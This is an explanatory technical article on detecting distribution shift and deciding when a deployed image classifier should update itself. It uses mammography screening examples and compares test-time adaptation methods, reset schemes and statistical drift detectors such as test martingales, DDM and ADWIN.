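# Monitoring for distribution shift before adapting a deployed model: how much evidence to wait for

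## Distribution shift and the decision to update a deployed model

A machine-learning classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, and its measured accuracy carries over to new examples only while they resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it now receives. Some deployed models can respond by changing their own parameters while in use. Others run alongside a monitor, a procedure that reads incoming data one example or batch at a time and measures the evidence that the distribution has changed. Deciding when to update is hard because an update based on a few noisy examples can make a sound model worse, while waiting for more examples keeps a failing model in service longer.

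A hospital might use a classifier to score mammograms and call women back for further tests if their score passes a threshold. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a scanner replacement at a clinic with 250 cases a week. The classifier could still rank suspicious images above healthy ones, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold, which upset the balance between catching cancers and clearing healthy women.

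The same thing happens in real clinics. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's mammography system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older one. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade alone tripled the recall rate of a commercial system, and resetting the threshold lowered the rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. According to Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, the human eye could hardly see the change in the images. Their audit of 498 British machines found between two and seven software versions in use for each scanner model, so such changes are routine.

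The hospital cannot simply check the classifier's answers, because most of the true diagnoses arrive late or never. A biopsy shows whether some of the women the hospital recalls have cancer. For the rest, an image counts as normal only after a clear follow-up screen, which in Britain comes three years later. Kelly and colleagues used a 39-month window to establish who had cancer.

### Three kinds of shift

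If x is an input (the image) and y is its correct label (cancer or no cancer), their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines the common kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The new scanner is roughly an example, since it produces sharper pictures of the same women, with the same disease rates. The example is inexact because a given pattern of pixels may be more or less suspicious when a different detector produced it.

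In label shift, the mix of labels p(y) changes but the appearance of each class does not. A system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays was trained on data in which 48.4% of images were abnormal, then deployed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, where 27.9% were. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that its F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Equipment and the mix of diseases probably differed too, so label shift explains only part of the fall.

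In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same while the probability of each outcome given an input, p(y|x), changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on patients before vaccination to predict death from COVID-19. Once most patients are vaccinated, the same scan indicates a lower risk of death, and the model dangerously overestimates that risk.

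Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that pure concept shift cannot be detected from inputs alone. Collecting more unlabelled scans therefore will not reveal it. Most methods for adapting a deployed model are designed for covariate shift.

A detected shift is also not necessarily harmful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to more than ten decimal places and the shift did almost no harm. A monitor that tracked a compressed version of those features still raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

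### Updating without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model's parameters from the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. It runs as a loop. The model predicts on a new example or batch; the software computes a loss, a number to be made small, from the predictions alone; and a gradient step then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(x; θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. The updated model handles the next example and is then updated again, so a bad step also affects how the model handles later examples.

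The simplest loss of this kind is prediction entropy, which is low when the classifier puts most of the probability on one class and high when it spreads probability across classes. For class probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A prediction of 99% cancer and 1% no cancer has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A prediction of 60% cancer and 40% no cancer has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the two-class maximum of 1 bit at even odds.

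Minimising entropy thus makes unsure predictions more confident in whichever answer the model already favours. Let p be the predicted probability of cancer and z its log-odds, which are positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below. The slope of the entropy with respect to z (in natural-log units) is −z·p(1 − p), so a step downhill moves z further from zero. The 60% prediction therefore moves towards 100% whether or not the woman has cancer.

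Minimising entropy works if the answer the model already leans towards is usually right. Tent, an early and influential method, relies on that assumption and limits the risk by adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge entropy losses suitable for modest covariate shifts in a reasonably calibrated model. They warn that under severe shifts or label shifts, these losses can reinforce confident mistakes or lead to collapse, where the classifier gives the same few answers whatever the input. The loss itself does not prevent collapse, because a model that declares every mammogram clear with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible loss.

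### False alarms and late alarms

If updates carry this risk, a monitor that detects when one is needed seems useful. The monitor can err by raising an alarm when the distribution has not changed (a false alarm) or by raising a true alarm late. The detection delay is the number of examples between the change and the alarm.

The mammography clinic shows why reducing false alarms increases missed changes, and vice versa. Suppose the clinic sees 250 women a week and the recall rate rises from 6.3% to 10.9%, the two rates that Kelly and colleagues found. Expected recalls rise from about 16 a week to about 27, though both vary considerably by chance. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 recalls or more, it will do so in roughly one unchanged week out of six, and will miss the new scanner in its first full week about one time in twenty. With a threshold of 25, false alarms drop to about one week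 in sixty, but the monitor misses the new scanner's first full week three times in ten. Early evidence of a real change looks much like chance variation, so a threshold high enough to exclude chance variation also excludes some of the evidence. The clinic can distinguish the two only by collecting more data, which takes time.

Kelly and colleagues faced this problem when they ran their system silently at two London screening services. After about two weeks it had recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and they moved the threshold. They also saw large swings from week to week. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes, such as a change in the patients. How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Cobb and Van Looveren observe that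 alarms in older systems triggered automatic retraining that took few resources, whereas modern models can take many resources to adapt.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Repeating a standard statistical test, the obvious way to monitor for shift, makes a false alarm more likely than the test's stated rate. That rate applies to a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. If an alarm is raised when the p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if nothing has changed) is below 0.05, at most 5% of such tests will give a false alarm. A monitor repeats the test after every case or every day, and each repetition is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by luck. One such result is enough to cause a false alarm, because the alarm isn't cancelled when the next p-value is higher.

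With 100 independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Looks at accumulating data share most of their cases, so the actual chance is lower, but the 5% guarantee still fails. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives unplanned monitoring as an example of a design that breaks it. With no limit on the sample size, the chance of a false alarm can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this problem back to the 1940s and to studies of extra-sensory perception.

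One patch is to divide the 5% allowance among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that this makes the test too conservative, because it ignores how much the looks overlap. Overlap also distorts the false-alarm rate of monitors that compare a sliding window of recent cases with a reference set of examples from before deployment. Cobb and Van Looveren set such a monitor to a p-value threshold of 1/1000, which would give a false alarm about every 1,000 steps if the looks were independent. False alarms were 11 times rarer than that with a window of 100 cases, and 72 times rarer with a window of 500. The operator therefore has a far less sensitive monitor than the one they asked for, and no way of knowing how much less sensitive it is.

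### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale replaces the p-value with a gambler's wealth. In the account of Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, the gambler starts with one dollar, bets at odds that are fair if nothing has changed, and never risks more than that dollar. In symbols, the wealth M begins at M₀ = 1, and each new example multiplies it by a payoff:

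Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × Bₜ, where Bₜ ≥ 0 and, if nothing has changed, Bₜ averages 1 given everything seen so far.

In the hospital, half of the old scanner's scores lie above their median. Suppose the gambler suspects that 70% of a new scanner's scores would lie above that same median. Each score above it multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, and each score below it multiplies the wealth by 0.6. While the old scanner is in place, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. The multipliers are likelihood ratios (0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5), and Ramdas and colleagues explain that these make the logarithm of wealth grow fastest in expectation if the suspicion is right.

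Nobody can expect to get rich in a fair game, and Jean Ville put a number on this in 1939. Ville's inequality states that, if nothing has changed,

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

A monitor that alerts when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Every bet was fair, so gamblers who stop on reaching 100 still have an average wealth of at most 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, their wealth alone would raise the average above 1. The bound holds however often anyone checks the monitor, however long it runs, and whenever someone stops it. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

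A stricter bound still means a longer delay, but the delay is now easy to calculate. If 70% of scores land above the old median, the wealth grows by about 8% per case. If betting starts the day the scanner changes, the wealth reaches 20 (a 5% bound) after about 36 cases, 100 after about 56, and 1,000 (a 0.1% bound) after about 84.

The method has two practical problems. First, the bets are fair only if the old median is right, and a hospital has to estimate it. In practice, many monitoring systems use bets on conformal p-values, the ranks of new scores among the reference scores, which raise the same concern about the reference set. Second, a gambler who bets on a change that has not yet come loses money. After 100 cases without a change, the wealth in this example is typically below 0.0002, and when the scanner does change, the wealth takes about 160 cases to reach 100 instead of 56. Podkopaev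 and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new gambler at every case and raise the alarm when any of them succeeds. With likelihood-ratio bets, this amounts to CUSUM, a classic change detector. The lifetime guarantee no longer holds, because with endless new starts some gambler eventually succeeds by chance, so the operator controls the average time to a false alarm instead.

### Four answers

When should the model update? Researchers and engineers have four main answers.

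1. Update on every example, since a model that waits goes on making the errors that adaptation might have fixed.
2. Update only after an alarm, so that the model its makers validated stays as it is until there is good evidence that the inputs have changed.
3. Collect evidence first, during an action delay in which the monitor runs and the parameters stay fixed, and then scale each update to the strength of that evidence.
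4. Raise an alarm only when the model's error has risen beyond a stated tolerance, the criterion in Podkopaev and Ramdas and in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), and leave the repair to people.

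## The case for updating on every example

The simplest policy is to update on every batch of inputs. Research on data streams calls such methods passive or blind because they adapt without first detecting a change. Their defenders argue that waiting for a detector delays adaptation. Even the well-chosen bet on a new scanner needs about 56 cases to reach a 1% false-alarm bound. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) add that a model may be too inaccurate to serve its purpose without adaptation, and that predictions cannot stop while somebody collects and labels new data.

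There may also be no moment of change to detect. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *RDumb* that real conditions often shift smoothly, as when day turns to night or dust builds up on a camera. A model that always adapts can follow such drift from the start, and nobody has to decide in advance how much evidence should trigger adaptation.

### Tent

Each of the normalisation layers that Tent adjusts first standardises a signal x and then rescales it:

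x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, x′ = γx̄ + β

An ordinary deployed network keeps the mean μ, standard deviation σ, scale γ and shift β in its normalization layers fixed. Tent recomputes μ and σ from the current batch, and moves γ and β by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the batch's predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Tent has no rule for when to stop updating.

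Wang and colleagues found that, on artificially corrupted images, more confident predictions were more often right, as Tent requires, and that heavier corruption raised the entropy. They then tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Tent's error rate was 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone. But on a harder shift, when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

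"Every example" usually means every batch, because μ and σ are poor estimates when they come from a few images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that methods of this family perform close to random guessing when they adapt to one image at a time, and suggests storing images until there are enough for a batch. The usual batch is 64 images, which a clinic with 250 cases a week would collect in about two days, so even this policy requires a short wait.

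The early tests also restarted the model from its original weights for each corruption. Press and colleagues removed the restarts. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, blends one corruption smoothly into the next over 7.5 million images, the kind of gradual change that is supposed to favour constant updating. On the easiest streams, a standard network, ResNet-50, was right 34.1% of the time with no adaptation, 3.9% with Tent, and 42.6% with only μ and σ recomputed. Tent's entropy steps therefore caused the drop, because their changes to the weights accumulate, whereas μ and σ are recomputed for each batch.

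### How minimising entropy leads to collapse

A model can reach zero entropy by giving every image the same answer with full confidence. Wang and colleagues expected to prevent this by optimising over a whole batch at once, using parameters shared by all its images, but a two-class example shows why sharing parameters is not enough.

Suppose that a chest X-ray classifier, after a change of equipment, is still right about every image but has become unsure. It gives abnormal images a 73% probability of being abnormal (log-odds of +1) and normal images a 27% probability (log-odds of −1). Let the method adjust a single number b, which it adds to the log-odds of every image and which starts at 0. With z now standing for an image's log-odds including b, the entropy slope given earlier makes each step

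b ← b + η × (average of z·p(1 − p) over the batch)

In a batch with equal numbers of both classes, the abnormal images push b up as much as the normal ones push it down, so b stays at 0. But suppose a ward sends its patients down together, and the first batch has nine abnormal images and one normal one. With a step size of 1, b rises to 0.16. No classification has changed yet, but abnormal images now have log-odds of 1.16 and normal ones −0.84, so the abnormal images push harder. From then on, even balanced batches raise b, by about 11% each. After 19 of them, b passes 1 and the classifier calls every image abnormal. Its accuracy is 100% until then and 50% afterwards, and a smaller step size only delays the drop.

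The outcome depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If it had been 90% sure of each image, the same lopsided batch would have moved b about as far, but the balanced batches would then have moved it back. Entropy changes little with b when predictions are very confident, so the images the classifier had become less sure of would have more effect on b. In this example, b recovers only if the initial confidence is above about 82%. Adaptation is most needed after a severe shift, but that is also when one unrepresentative batch is most likely to ruin it, because the shift leaves the model unsure.

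Real networks show the same pattern. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on noisy images one at a time. A few early images had a very high loss, and soon after Tent updated on them, the network gave every image the same label.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, worked out when such a drift continues and when it stops. By their definition, a model has collapsed when some classes still occur in the data but the model's probability of predicting them has fallen to zero. In their simplified case, a classifier sorts numbers drawn from two bell curves and keeps re-estimating the centre of each curve from the numbers it has itself assigned to that curve. Let ε be the share of the numbers labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. The estimated centre of class 0 moves towards class 1 as long as

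ε > 1 − d/D

where D is the distance between the true centres, and d is the distance that remains between the estimated centre of class 0 and the true centre of class 1. At the start d equals D, so any error at all begins the drift. If ε then stays at 10%, the centre moves a tenth of the way and stops. Collapse requires errors that keep growing. An adapting classifier can easily supply them, since a centre that has moved towards the other class captures more of that class's examples. A higher update rate speeds up the process.

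### Keeping the updates and limiting the damage

Supporters of constant updating mostly responded by making each update safer. The best-known early methods, CoTTA, EATA and SAR, appeared in 2022 and 2023. Later work uses them mainly as baselines or as components of new methods.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA to address two problems. Errors build up as a model learns from its own wrong answers, and the model forgets what it learned in training. To limit the build-up of errors, CoTTA takes its training targets from a "teacher", a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow running average of the adapting copy's weights. If the original model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of that image (*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, 2026). To limit forgetting,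 CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. The 2022 paper tested the method on four classification tasks and one segmentation task.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* in response to noisy gradients. They sorted images by entropy and found that adapting to the most uncertain ones lowered accuracy, so EATA skips any image whose entropy is above a threshold, typically 40% of the maximum, and gives more weight to the confident images that remain. To save computation, it also skips images whose predictions resemble the recent average. A penalty, Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², discourages forgetting by keeping each parameter θᵢ near its original value θᵢ⁰, with a larger weight ωᵢ on the parameters that matter most for the original kind of data.

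With two classes, EATA's usual threshold corresponds to a confidence of about 92%. EATA would have skipped every image in the X-ray example, preventing both the collapse and any adaptation. Seto and colleagues similarly object that a filter leaves few updates at the start, when the model most needs them, and that some images may never contribute. Their method, REALM, reduces the influence of uncertain images instead of discarding them.

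*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which keeps the entropy filter and adds two safeguards. It steers the parameters towards regions where a small change to them hardly affects the entropy, so that a bad gradient does less harm. It also restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy falls below a floor, on the theory that extreme confidence is a symptom of collapse. According to the follow-up paper *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), the filter is meant to remove images with large, noisy gradients, and it uses entropy because checking each image's gradient directly is infeasible.

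Only some safeguards worked on long streams. On the medium streams of Press and colleagues, the unadapted network was right 17.3% of the time, CoTTA 7.7% and EATA 35.4%. Without its penalty, which was meant to prevent forgetting, EATA scored 1.1%, so the filter alone was not enough and the penalty was needed to prevent collapse. On a vision transformer, another kind of network, EATA did worse than no adaptation, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds a similar long-run decline in newer methods that use a teacher, including on shifts other than image corruption.

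### Resetting the model

RDumb, the baseline that Press and colleagues proposed, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps to erase the errors that accumulate. It uses EATA's filter without the penalty. It scored 38.9% on the medium streams, and on average it beat every other method they tested.

The schedule resets the model regardless of how well it is performing. On the hardest streams, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average, and that the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. The best interval also varies. When they added fixed resets to their own system, average accuracy was 7.7% with an interval of 1,000 steps and 35.9% with an interval of 20,000. At 250 cases a week, 1,000 batches would take nearly five years, so a clinic could not simply copy the published setting.

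PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues built on their analysis, slows the model's adaptation instead of resetting the model. Measuring ε requires labels, so PeTTA instead tracks how far the average features of each class have moved from their values before deployment. The further they have moved, the more strongly PeTTA pulls the parameters back towards the original ones and the smaller it makes its updates. It needs a small sample of unlabelled data from before deployment for this comparison.

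The scheme that Lim and colleagues propose, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), resets when predictions concentrate on a few classes. For each batch it averages the network's raw class scores, converts the result into probabilities p̂ and computes

C = Σ p̂ log p̂

C is the entropy of the batch's predictions with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it runs from −6.9, when the predictions are spread evenly, to 0, when they all fall on one class. A high C can result from collapse or from lopsided data, such as those from a screening clinic where nearly every correct answer is "clear". ASR therefore compares C with the running average of C and resets layers when C is higher. It resets at least the half of the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and more if C is far above the average. A further penalty pulls important parameters back towards the values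 learned before the reset.

The running average needs a warm-up before it can be used to judge what is normal. ASR starts it at a high value to prevent early resets, and returns it to that value after every reset. The more often the adapted and original models disagree, the more slowly the average settles. With the published settings for ResNet-50, the starting value loses half its weight in about 9 batches if the two models disagree on half the images, and in about 46 batches if they disagree on 90%. At the clinic, 46 batches would take 12 weeks. The model keeps updating throughout, because ASR waits for evidence only before it undoes updates.

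Lim and colleagues used shared code to rerun the main methods with ResNet-50 on Press and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| EATA without penalty, plus RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
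| EATA without penalty, plus ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

PeTTA is safe on all three levels, though its gains on the easy streams are modest. ASR's advantage is largest on the hard streams, where the classifier still gets more than 80% of examples wrong. EATA's result on those streams is fragile, since it scored 0.8% here but Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%.

ASR still depends on a monitor. It checks the model's predictions, rather than the inputs, against a threshold based on a running average, and some batches will exceed it by chance and trigger a false reset. Lim and colleagues argue that these false resets are harmless or even useful, since a batch with concentrated predictions would have pushed the model in a bad direction. When they lowered the threshold in one experiment to cause more false resets, accuracy rose. A false alarm does little harm here because it only returns part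 of the network to a state its developers had already tested. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) relies more on detection and times the resets with two measures of drift, which added 2 to 3 points to RDumb's accuracy on the medium streams.

### The quality of the evidence

Newer models still need such safeguards. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP, a widely used model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. One of these, test-time prompt tuning, makes 64 altered views of an image, keeps the tenth on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts a few of the numbers that encode the written description to lower the entropy. With its normal reset after every image, it scored 52% on a set of difficult photographs, against 48% for unadapted CLIP.

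Huang and colleagues removed the reset and measured accuracy over successive groups of 500 images. Accuracy fell from 50.6% in the first group to 41.2%, then 17.4%, 10.8% and 8.8%, and ended at 3.3%. Longer gaps between resets made the decline worse. An operator who had checked only the first 500 images would have seen a model slightly better than the unadapted one.

They then tested whether the updates or the errors in them caused the failure. Using the true labels, they selected only the views that the model classified correctly and let it update without resets. Accuracy stayed around 60% or higher to the end. It stayed almost as high when they replaced 20% of the correct views with wrong ones. With 50% replaced, accuracy was 29.4% in the first group and 1.8% in the second. A deployed system has no labels, so it could not select views this way, but the experiment shows that continuous updating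 can tolerate a fair amount of error before it fails abruptly.

Huang and colleagues recommend periodic resets, a memory of past images that steadies the updates, or a reset after every image with the history stored outside the model. A memory kept one version of prompt tuning at about 50% accuracy for the whole stream without resets. Some methods leave CLIP's parameters fixed and use each new image only to update stored examples or statistics. These methods took the top five places on tasks such as telling apart breeds of pets or models of car. But on corrupted images, the closest of these tests to a change of scanner, updating the normalisation layers worked best. SAR reached 31.6% and DeYO, a later method with a stricter filter, reached 35.0%, compared with 25.5% for unadapted CLIP and 26.9% for Tent.

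## The case for updating only after an alarm

In most weeks, a mammography clinic installs no new scanner or software. The classifier already suits the images in those weeks, so updating it would help little, and an unrepresentative batch could make it less accurate. Supporters of alarms conclude that the parameters should stay fixed until a detector triggers adaptation.

*EmbodiTTA* (Ma, Kwon and Ma, 2025) tested how much accuracy a model gains by continuing to update between changes. A classifier sorted small photographs into 10 classes. The photographs had 15 kinds of corruption, one after another, with 10,000 images of each. A model that kept updating was right 78.2% of the time. A model that updated on only the first 128 images of each corruption was right 77.8% of the time, so updating on the other 99% of the images added 0.4 percentage points. But the experimenters knew when each corruption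 began, which a deployed system would have to detect.

### Watching the error rate

The Drift Detection Method, from 2004, monitors the classifier's mistakes, so it needs the correct label soon after each prediction. It can detect concept shift, but the label requirement rules it out for the screening clinic.

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the share of errors so far, p. After i examples, chance alone gives p a standard deviation of

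s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While the distribution stays the same, the error rate of a learning classifier should fall or hold steady. The method therefore stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ, and compares later values with them:

- warning: p + s ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- alarm: p + s ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

At the warning, the software starts storing examples. If the error rate then falls back, the software keeps the current classifier. If the error rate reaches the alarm level, the software discards that classifier and trains a new one using only the examples stored since the warning.

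Gama and colleagues tried this on eight artificial streams whose labelling rule changed every 1,000 examples. With the detector, a neural network's final error fell from 48.9% to 1.9% on one stream and from 35.1% to 0.2% on another. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little and did slightly worse with the detector on three streams. Several streams reversed the labels at each change, which is the most favourable case for discarding old data.

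A harder test used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, where nobody knew whether or when the market had changed. A decision tree trained on all the earlier records got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong, and one trained on only the last year of records got 12.5% wrong. A tree trained on the data the detector selected got 10.4% wrong. Gama and colleagues also tried 134 different starting dates for the training data and used the test labels to find the best one, which gave the same error as the detector. On census data collected at a single time, the method raised no alarms.

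### A false alarm from a lucky start

The alarm level depends on the lowest error rate on record, and the early records are noisy. The method approximates chance variation with a bell curve, which needs about 30 examples. Suppose it starts recording minima at the 30th. A classifier with a true error rate of 20% should have made about six errors by then, which would give p = 0.20, s = 0.073 and an alarm level of 0.42.

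About 4% of the time, though, such a classifier makes two or fewer errors in its first 30 examples. With two errors, pₘᵢₙ is 0.067 and sₘᵢₙ is 0.046, so the alarm level is 0.067 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.20. A lucky start lowers both terms, because the estimated standard deviation shrinks with the error rate.

The classifier then goes back to getting one example in five wrong. On average, p + s reaches the warning level at about the 45th example and the alarm level at about the 140th. The data distribution hasn't changed, but the software replaces a sound classifier with one trained on fewer than 100 examples.

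This failure is more likely with more accurate classifiers. With a true error rate of 2%, the chance of no errors in the first 30 examples is 55%. If that happens, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ are both zero, and the next error raises the alarm. Waiting for 300 examples before recording a minimum would cut the chance of an error-free start to 0.2%.

After a long quiet period, the method has the opposite fault and reacts slowly, because p averages every example since the last alarm and so changes little with each new one. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 40% after 1,000 quiet examples, the alarm comes about 150 examples later. After 10,000 quiet examples, it takes about 420.

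### ADWIN and the length of the window

One remedy is to average over only the most recent examples, but someone must choose how many. With a true error rate of 20%, the error rate over the last 50 examples has a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, which hides all but large changes. Over the last 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points, but 500 examples must arrive after a change before they fill half the window.

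ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids a fixed length. Its window grows while the average holds steady and shrinks when the average changes. After each new example, ADWIN considers ways of splitting the window W into an older part W₀ and a newer part W₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m ), where m = 1/(1/|W₀| + 1/|W₁|)

Here |W| is the number of examples in the window and δ is the permitted probability of a false cut at each step. The number m is an effective sample size, always smaller than the size of the smaller part, so a few new examples can justify a cut only if they differ greatly from the old ones. This value of m comes from the original ADWIN paper and is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which the bound is derived from. Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* gives twice this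 value, which makes the bound too small by a factor of √2.

With δ at 1%, the error rates of two halves of 50 examples each must differ by 46 percentage points before ADWIN makes a cut. Halves of 500 must differ by 16 points, and halves of 5,000 by 5.5. The lucky start that caused a false alarm in the Drift Detection Method therefore doesn't trigger a cut in ADWIN. By the 140th example, the error rate is 7% over the first 30 examples and 20% over the next 110. That gap is 13 points, and ADWIN would require 48.

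ADWIN also handles a long stable period better than the Drift Detection Method does. When the error rate jumps from 20% to 40%, ADWIN typically cuts its window after about 195 new examples, whether the rate had been stable for 1,000 examples or 10,000. The Drift Detection Method reacts slightly faster after 1,000 stable examples but takes more than twice as long as ADWIN after 10,000.

Small changes take much longer to detect. ADWIN can track any number between 0 and 1, so the clinic could use it to follow its recall rate, which requires no labels. Suppose that after four stable years at 250 women a week, the rate rises from 6.3% to 10.9%, as in the scanner comparison by Kelly and colleagues. ADWIN would need about 4,300 women imaged on the new scanner, or 17 weeks, to detect the rise. The bound assumes the data vary as widely as possible, so it is very conservative for rare events such as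 recalls.

Despite that caution, the guarantee is weaker than an anytime-valid one, because δ applies to each step separately. Bifet and Gavaldà limit the harm from a false cut. In their decision trees, an alarm starts a new tree alongside the old one, and the new tree replaces the old one only if it proves more accurate.

### Restoring the original weights

Most deployed neural networks receive no labels, so their detectors have to measure something other than errors. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, use the means and variances inside the network's normalisation layers, which differ between foggy and noisy images, for example. They run every batch through a frozen copy of the original network so that updates to the working model don't affect the measurement.

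For each batch, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the batch's means and variances and a running average of earlier ones. The divergence is small once the running average has settled into the current conditions, and it jumps when a new kind of corruption arrives. The method raises an alarm when the latest divergence is more than 15 standard deviations above its recent mean. Each batch holds 64 or 128 images, and the first 10 batches only fill the comparison window, so no alarm is possible in the first 640 to 1,280 images, which the clinic would take two and a half to five weeks to collect.

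The alarm restores the original weights. Tent, the entropy-minimising adaptation method used here, still updates on every batch, so the detector limits the damage from constant updating but does not replace it. On small photographs in 100 classes, Tent's error rose from 37.5% on the first corruption to 96.9% on the fifteenth. It averaged 68.4%, compared with 46.3% for a network that never adapted. With the detector, Tent averaged 31.6%, close to the 31.3% from resetting by hand at the exact moment of each change. On ImageNet-C, the detector cut Tent's error from 69.5% to 60.1%.

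Faint corruptions produced smaller jumps, and the detector missed several changes. Tent's updates also did less harm on these images, and the detector still lowered Tent's error from 26.7% to 25.2%. Resetting after a detected change has an advantage over RDumb's fixed schedule only where conditions change abruptly enough to detect.

### Comparing a short window with a long one

DA-TTA uses one number both to adapt the model and to detect changes. Wang, Chi and colleagues, in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, record the typical mean and variance of the network's internal features before deployment. During use, DA-TTA adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers to bring the features back towards those values, and adds an entropy loss on confident predictions. The distance that remains, averaged over the C channels of a layer,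 is

L = (1/C) Σ ( |mean now − mean before| + |variance now − variance before| )

When conditions change, L rises because the adjustments suited the old conditions. DA-TTA raises an alarm when the average of L over the last 3 batches exceeds 1.1 times its average over the last 15. According to the appendix to *Distribution Alignment*, these tests used batches of 40, so the detector compares roughly the last 120 images with the last 600. After an alarm, DA-TTA resets the scales and shifts to their original values, re-estimates the normalisation from the new batch and empties both windows. It cannot raise another alarm until about 600 more images have refilled the long window, but the model keeps updating between alarms.

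Wang, Chi and colleagues tested DA-TTA on ImageNet-C with the images sorted by class, an order in which most methods of this kind perform badly. DA-TTA's error was 68.6%, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted network and 99.2% for Tent. They did not run the same stream without the alarm, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from it. When they restarted adaptation for each corruption, which made a detector unnecessary, the error was 64.8%. The error was therefore almost 4 percentage points higher with automatic detection than with known change points, though the automatic version's smaller batches may explain part of the gap.

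### Adapting on demand

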